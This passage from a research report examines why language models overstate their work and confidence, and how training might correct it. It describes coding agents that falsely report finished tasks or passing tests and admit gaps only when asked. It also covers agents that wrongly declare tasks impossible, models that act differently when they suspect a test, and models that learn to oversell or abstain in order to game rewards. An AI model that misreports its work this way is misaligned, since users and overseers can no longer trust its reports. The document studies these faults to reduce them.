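Those who disagreed with Greenblatt mostly accepted that the behaviour occurs. The longest reply in the discussion came from an employee of an AI company, who thought the behaviour more common after reading the essay than before. But the employee objected to calling such models "pretty misaligned", arguing that they follow simple habits that worked well in training, don't plan to deceive anyone and generally admit the behaviour when asked. That would make the fault easier to detect, and less dangerous, than the strategic deception that many safety researchers had expected by now. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, and had already written that he doubted the models were pursuing coherent goals of their own.

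Other readers questioned Greenblatt's comparison with people. He had written that he would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. One reader replied that a manager who saw a hundred junior employees each make the same beginner's mistake wouldn't draw that conclusion. Because a model starts every conversation afresh, it is arguably more like those hundred beginners than like one colleague who never learns. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't change the problem for the user.

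Another objection is that some of these failures may come from a lack of skill. An agent that can't tell a good test from a poor one will report success in good faith. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell whether lack of skill is the cause. If it is, more capable models should overstate less as they make fewer mistakes, except on tasks at the edge of their ability, which is where he mostly uses them.

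He gave about a 70 per cent chance that these faults would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would virtually disappear, for tasks equally demanding for the models of that time. He expected them to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. The year isn't over, but there were early signs of progress. One participant in the discussion found Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released within days of the essay, better at finishing whole tasks.

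### Rates from Anthropic's own tests

Developers publish figures on some of this behaviour in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and faults. Anthropic's cards show a large improvement in how honestly its models summarise their coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for software developers, the June 2026 card gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries, against 65.2 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a smaller class of model, so the comparison mixes progress over time with a difference in capability. The rates also depend on the situations the test designers chose, so they don't measure how often a typical user gets a dishonest summary.

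The same card shows why one good score isn't enough. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic documented six recurring faults in 886 real sessions of internal use. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips such checks can describe its work accurately and still be wrong about whether the result is correct.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. It was also less likely to "hallucinate inputs", which includes claiming to have tools that nobody provided.

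Progress on factual questions was less steady. In July, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, only about half of the extra answers were right.

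The MASK test measures honesty under pressure, meaning whether prompts can push a model into asserting what it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4 per cent, up from 90.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless.

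Test results may also be less informative about newer models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that reports its work carefully when it suspects a test might be less careful otherwise. Anthropic's advice to developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes guidance on turns that end before the work is done and on the model's final reports. Anthropic evidently expects customers to encounter these problems, though the guidance doesn't show how common they are.

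These figures all describe one company's models, and the company chose the tests. Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably worse in use than he expected from their system cards. He suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to its own measures, and that commercial incentives may play a part. Some of the discrepancy also arises because his tasks differ from those in Anthropic's tests, as he acknowledges.

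### Models that claim too little

Models sometimes underestimate their chances of success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through a task, Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 37 per cent at the halfway point and 17 per cent at three quarters, 10 points below its actual success rate of 27 per cent. The drop did not help identify failing runs, because confidence fell in 97 per cent of all runs and fell slightly more in those that succeeded. A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

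Barkan and colleagues saw the reverse in Claude Sonnet models, whose overconfidence grew as they worked. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, and nobody has tested which of these differences matter. The contrast does show that a model family has no fixed level of confidence that one could measure once and correct for.

Agents also say in ordinary text that they can't do things they probably can. Greenblatt found that when an agent failed at something difficult but probably achievable, it often declared the task impossible or blamed an obstacle that wasn't clearly there. In the replies to his essay, a user reports that Opus 4.6 would correctly identify the proper fix for a design fault, call it prohibitively large and apply a stopgap instead. When told to undo the stopgap, it would make the proper fix, usually in less time than the stopgap had taken.

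Saying that a task can't be done, like saying that it is done, can let an agent stop early and make the result look better than admitting that it gave up. An agent might therefore understate its ability and overstate its work in the same summary.

False denials, in which a model says it can't do something it can, are probably undercounted. A user who is wrongly told that an agent can't edit a file may never ask again, so the error can go unnoticed, whereas a false claim of ability is soon exposed when the agent tries. Benchmarks that report only a model's average overconfidence also hide false denials, because a few underestimates are outweighed by many overestimates.

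### How much of this comes from human ratings

None of these studies varied the human ratings, so they don't show how much of the overstatement the ratings cause. Human ratings are still in use. Anthropic states in its September 2026 card that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other things, but it doesn't state how much weight their choices have.

The link between preference ratings and overstated confidence is weakest for numerical forecasts. Raters seldom see a model predict its chances on a coding task, so any effect of their preferences would have to carry over from other kinds of answer. A comparison of Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B shows that other factors can have a large effect. Both started from the same model, so they share whatever ratings went into it, yet on TBLite the gap between predicted and actual success is 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. About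 13 points of that 16-point difference come from Tmax-9B's higher success rate, and only about 3 from its lower predictions.

Estimates of finished code don't fit the explanation well either. Raters' dislike of admitted doubt might lead a model to praise its own work, but it wouldn't obviously make Gemini overrate GPT's code more than its own. Changing the instructions also lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points without retraining the models.

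Ratings are most likely to affect unprompted summaries, because these resemble what a rater sees, and a rater who can't check the work has to rely on the report. Greenblatt suspects a broader cause, poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. In the forum discussion, a researcher describes a word game in which a language model had to link words through common phrases. It learned to state emphatically that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, because the reward model then scored them higher. An automatic grader that responds to emphasis can evidently be enough to teach a model to oversell its work.

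The closest thing to a direct test so far is the simulated shop, where assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to claim product features they had no information about. An equivalent test for coding agents would compare two copies of a model, one trained on ratings of its final reports and the other on ratings people gave after running the code, by counting how often each copy falsely claims to have finished.

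## Correcting the ratings, the reward and the training target

Developers can try to improve the ratings, correct the reward model that learns from them, or score a model's stated confidence directly against the right answers. Scoring against right answers has given the largest improvements in experiments, but it requires questions with an answer key, and developers often rely on human ratings because they don't have one.

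### Instructions, training and time

Telling raters to check facts is unlikely to be enough. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were told to look for errors, but they still missed more factual errors in assertive text. The researchers suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters. They didn't test these measures, and they expect them to reduce the influence of first impressions only partly.

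The evidence that giving raters more time would help is indirect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to record how raters read a prompt and two answers before choosing one. In about half of the trials, raters reread an answer, most often the one they went on to choose, and they rarely went back to the prompt. Raters agreed more when they had reread an answer and less when they had taken a long time.

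Extra time may still help even if raters agree less on pairs they spend longer on, since hard pairs probably take longer and also cause more disagreement. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy here, because raters who all trust a confident tone will agree with one another. Rereading an answer also doesn't check its claims the way looking them up does. In Wen's experiment, even programmers who could run the code approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained with PPO.

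Even if raters caught every error, a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would still penalise hedges. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 70 of them with right answers, raters who spot half the errors choose the plain version 85 times, and raters who spot them all choose it 70 times. The reward model would learn to score the plain version 1.73 points higher from the first set of ratings and 0.85 points higher from the second. Better checking therefore cuts the penalty by about half, but the rest remains until the reward model can detect errors.

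### Relabelling selected pairs

A developer can also correct ratings after collecting them. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena, where voters strongly disliked refusals, often when the other answer supplied toxic content. They took the pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data.

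Before the swaps, the reward model picked the safe answer on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2 per cent, and its scores on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. It still failed more than half of the safety questions, but the gain is large for so little work.

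Movva and colleagues didn't try this on hedges, and the method wouldn't transfer directly. Refusing a toxic request is nearly always right, so swapping the labels in bulk does little harm, but a hedge is right only when the answer is doubtful. In the example where the plain version wins 85 of 100 pairs, swapping 35 of those 85 labels at random would make the two versions win equally often, but about 29 of the 35 swaps would fall on pairs with correct answers. The reward model would then learn to score hedged and plain answers equally, which is better than penalizing hedges but wouldn't train a language model to hedge in the right places.

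With an answer key, a developer could swap only the 15 labels where a plain wrong answer won. The developer could also replace the raters' labels by writing each answer with and without a hedge. The plain version would be marked as chosen when the content is right, and the hedged version when it is wrong. Movva and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who find an unwanted association in their data could generate new answers that guard against it.

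### Teaching the reward model what a confidence score means

Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model instead. Their first method, PPO-M, starts from an existing reward model and trains it further on preference pairs with random confidence scores added. Each answer appears once with a high score and once with a low one, from the same ranges as in their test of reward models. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

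A reward model that gives every answer an extra point for high confidence has a loss of 1.63. If it ignores the confidence score, the loss is 1.39. If it adds a point for high confidence on chosen answers and subtracts one for high confidence on rejected answers, the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore pushes the model towards rewarding high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After training, the reward model did prefer low confidence on rejected answers, and its ranking of answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

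The method needs no answer key, but it treats every rejected answer as bad. To limit this problem, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality when the dataset recorded that difference. The training data also contain no confidence scores from 4 to 6, so the loss doesn't teach the reward model when moderate confidence is appropriate.

### Adjusting the reward during training

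Their second method, PPO-C, doesn't change the reward model. It removes the confidence score from an answer, has the reward model score what is left, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The reward for training is

r = r′ + 2 × (r′ − average) × (s − 0.5)

where r′ is the score of the bare answer and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average of 0.8, the rule gives these rewards:

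| Score of the bare answer | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (above average) | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 (below average) | −0.28 | 0.56 |

Stating more confidence raises the reward when the answer scores above average and lowers it when the answer scores below. But the reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so moderate confidence is never the best choice for a model that is unsure. Suppose its answer has a 70 per cent chance of scoring 1.2 and a 30 per cent chance of scoring 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.94 if it states 0.7, but 1.00 if it states complete confidence. If the chance of the high score were below 60 per cent, the best choice would be to state 0. A model trained to the optimum on this rule would therefore state only zero or complete confidence.

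PPO-C also relies on the reward model's score being correct. If the reward model gives a wrong answer a high score, perhaps because the answer is detailed and well formatted, PPO-C rewards the language model for expressing confidence in it. The average that PPO-C compares each score with covers many prompts, so an answer may also fall below it merely because its prompt tends to attract low scores.

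### Lower numbers, but little better sorting

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on the same six datasets as before. These are the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning, with ECE first and accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.839 (11.9%) | 0.803 (10.5%) |
| SciQ | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.032 (90.6%) |
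| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.046 (77.0%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 (46.5%) | 0.399 (47.0%) | 0.349 (44.6%) |
| Object counting | 0.508 (49.1%) | 0.479 (50.5%) | 0.441 (50.9%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 (50.5%) | 0.385 (50.2%) | 0.332 (48.0%) |

Both methods lowered the error on every dataset, and accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 points. Scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general conversation and problem solving, stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the error remained large wherever the model often failed. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model was right about 10 per cent of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 91 per cent.

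The corrections did little to help users pick out wrong answers. AUROC never rose above 0.61 for either method, and on SciQ it fell from 0.65 with ordinary PPO to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C. Both methods still did better than the control run with confidence prompts, where AUROC on SciQ was only 0.50. The corrections evidently prevented most of the damage that a biased reward does to confidence scores. Beyond that, they mainly lowered the scores, which a developer could also do by rescaling them afterwards.

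The DPO version, CDPO, adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss. Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. On TruthfulQA without reasoning, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104 and accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.1 per cent. On SciQ, ECE rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097, but AUROC improved from 0.58 to 0.72, a bigger gain in discrimination than either PPO method achieved on that dataset.

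Part of CDPO's benefit came from more training. A control model trained with ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without confidence scores, reached an ECE of 0.212 on TruthfulQA, about 40 per cent of the total improvement achieved with CDPO. On SciQ the control did far better than CDPO, with an ECE of 0.015. Leng and colleagues report some loss of performance with CDPO and suggest that it needs more tuning.

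### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer computes the score from that list. To find the part that represents hedging, the researchers gave the model many answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers without it. They averaged the lists for each group and took the difference, which gives a direction. They then subtracted from every new text's list the component that lay along this direction:

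corrected list = list − α × (component along the direction)

When α is 1, this removes the component completely.

Removing the hedging direction shrank the reward models' penalty on doubt and also made their scoring of doubt more sensible. After the correction, a reward model still scored the plain version higher on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but it scored the hedged version higher where it ranked them wrongly. The reward models seem to have contained usable information about their own reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had masked.

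For confidence labels, the researchers removed three directions, one each for "low", "medium" and "high". They again measured success by the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
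| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in the two models built on Llama. Those two initially had the highest correlations, so the directions probably carried real information about correctness as well as bias. Subtracting at a strength of 1.5 leaves half of the component with its sign reversed, and the correlation nearly disappears in every model that had one. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent when the researchers removed the hedging direction, but removing the confidence-label directions may not be as harmless.

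The correction requires few resources and doesn't change the training procedure, but Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected scores. We don't yet know whether such a model would hedge in the right places.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

When the right answer is known, a developer can reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. The usual tool is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If a model states confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong.

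Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is smallest when q is exactly 0.7. The same calculation works for any probability, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, exaggeration would pay:

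| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The distance penalty is linear, like PPO-C's rule, and it has the same flaw.

The Brier score alone would be a disastrous reward, however. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and never receive a penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with the usual reward for being right:

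reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus the Brier penalty

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p × (1 − p), which simplifies to p². An answer with a 70 per cent chance earns 0.49 on average, one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

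Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the examples lacked one of the two paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The model wrote out its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a numerical confidence score. The researchers also tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

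| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

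On the training task, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. AUROC also rose, so the confidence scores became more informative as well as lower. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is still a serious error but less than half that of the model trained only for correctness. A separate model trained to predict correctness did almost as well on ECE, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and required running two large models.

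The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09.

### When a model gives up

If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more on average from a wrong answer than from an honest attempt. When the penalty counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p × (2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. An honest attempt with a 30 per cent chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

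Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being right only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Being right, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
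| Being right, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| The Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost more than half of its right answers to hard questions but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty cut accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty on one mathematics dataset, but it did no noticeable harm on another.

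This reward doesn't distinguish an honest abstention from a deliberate mistake, and it discards answers that the model could have given with a warning. A user may still prefer "Unknown" to such an answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with complete confidence or speculate with very little confidence.

They also prove that the rewards that avoid this problem are closely related to penalties for guessing. Suppose there is a series of quizzes, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, so that answering is worthwhile above 20 per cent confidence in one and above 80 per cent in another. A model that states 70 per cent confidence in effect answers in every quiz with a threshold below 70 per cent and abstains from the rest. Damani's reward is a weighted average of the scores on such quizzes, with more weight on those with smaller penalties.

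Other weightings let a developer choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. One of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 70 per cent, stating 0.7 is still best, but stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Models trained on such rewards tended to be less overconfident, but this reward also lowered accuracy on easy questions in one mathematics dataset from 53 to 33 per cent.

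### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The formula for Damani's reward implies no conflict between accuracy and calibration, but it describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. It solved 59.5 per cent of the problems after training with a right-or-wrong reward, but only 52.1 per cent after training with RLCR. On two Qwen models, RLCR lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a possible explanation: the updates that raise accuracy and those that reduce calibration error can push the model's parameters in opposing directions. The paper's method separates the two objectives, and in tests on mathematics and code it matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

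Lee and Lee's method asks the model for one confidence score for its reasoning and another for its answer. When the answer is right, it penalises a gap between the two. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning, in addition to the Brier penalty. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
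| None | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC also recovered much of the lost accuracy on Llama, reaching 56.7 per cent. Some of its lower calibration error may come from a bias towards understating confidence, because with the extra penalties the reward is no longer strictly proper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would maximise its expected reward by stating about 58 per cent confidence. This bias helps when models are overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated. The rise in AUROC suggests that the second confidence score also adds some information.

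A single right-or-wrong outcome gives a noisy estimate of a probability, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the starting model attempt each question several times. If the model is right in 7 of 10 attempts, its estimated chance of being right is 70 per cent. The method combines this rate with whether each attempt was right to set a target confidence for that attempt, then writes the target into the example answer in place of the model's own number. The paper proves that, averaged over the attempts, the best confidence for the question is still the true probability.

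### A separate reward for admitting faults

A confidence score suits a question with one answer better than a long piece of work, where the user needs to know which part went wrong. One proposal is to have the model follow its answer or report with a statement of any faults, and to reward that statement only for honesty. OpenAI published work on this idea in December 2025, under the name "confessions".

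Separating the rewards lowers the detection rate needed for honesty to earn more than a false claim. In the earlier example of an agent that reports "done", checks had to catch about 44 per cent of false claims. Now suppose that the second statement earns 1 if a grader accepts it as honest and 0 otherwise, and that its content does not affect the reward for the report. A false "nothing to admit" earns 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the grader catches it. A truthful admission earns 1 if the grader recognises it as truthful, so it earns more than the false statement whenever q is above 0.

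Graders can also wrongly reject truthful admissions, however. If they reject a fraction e of them, honesty earns an average reward of 1 − e, which is more than dishonesty earns only if q is larger than e. A grader that can't see what happened has a q of 0, so a separate reward makes weak checking more effective but doesn't replace checking.

The method also leaves the incentive for the original report unchanged. An agent could write "all tests pass" for the user and admit in the second statement that it never ran them, and a user who read only the report would still be misled. Greenblatt's agents behaved somewhat like this, admitting gaps only when he asked. A model also can't admit a fault it hasn't noticed. The method would be most useful to someone who reads the second statement every time, such as a developer monitoring many agents.

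### Tasks without an answer key

The experiments with the Brier score all used questions that a program could mark as right or wrong. Many requests to an assistant, such as those for advice, a summary or a plan, have no answer key. Tan and colleagues list partial credit as a problem for future work, and warn that mistakes in marking can affect the confidence a model learns. If the marker wrongly fails a tenth of the right answers, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time learns to state 63 per cent confidence.

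One could use human approval as the outcome instead of correctness, but the model would then learn to predict approval. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and raters approve all of those and half of the 30 wrong ones. A proper scoring rule would then train the model to state 85 per cent confidence, which matches the approval rate but is 15 percentage points above its accuracy.

PPO-M and PPO-C rely on the reward model's judgement of quality, so they apply to any prompt but also inherit that model's errors. Developers who want calibrated confidence on open-ended tasks have to hope that what a model learns on checkable questions carries over, which so far it does only partly. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on mathematics, its ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduced the ECE on other subjects to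 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

These tests also measured a number that the prompt asked for, so they don't show whether the trained models would write "I think" before a doubtful claim in ordinary conversation, or report unfinished work more candidly.

### Too much doubt, and users who dislike it

A correction can also make a model underconfident. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on some type of question but states 75 per cent confidence, and a user checks every answer with a stated confidence below 80 per cent. The user looks up 100 answers to find 5 mistakes, and will probably soon start ignoring low confidence scores. A reward that favours hedging regardless of the facts would produce this underconfidence, so anyone correcting a model needs to measure underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

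Users' preferences are another obstacle. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers won 36 percentage points more often in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, they found that answers giving direct advice won 7 points more often than those asking a clarifying question. A company that trains its model to express more doubt may lose such comparisons to a competitor, even if its model is more trustworthy.

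A direct answer can still include a warning, as in "The canal opened in 1869 (confidence: 70 per cent)". A developer could also show the number beside the answer instead of in the text, or display a warning only when confidence falls below some level. Companies also have a practical reason to want such numbers, because they can be used to improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.
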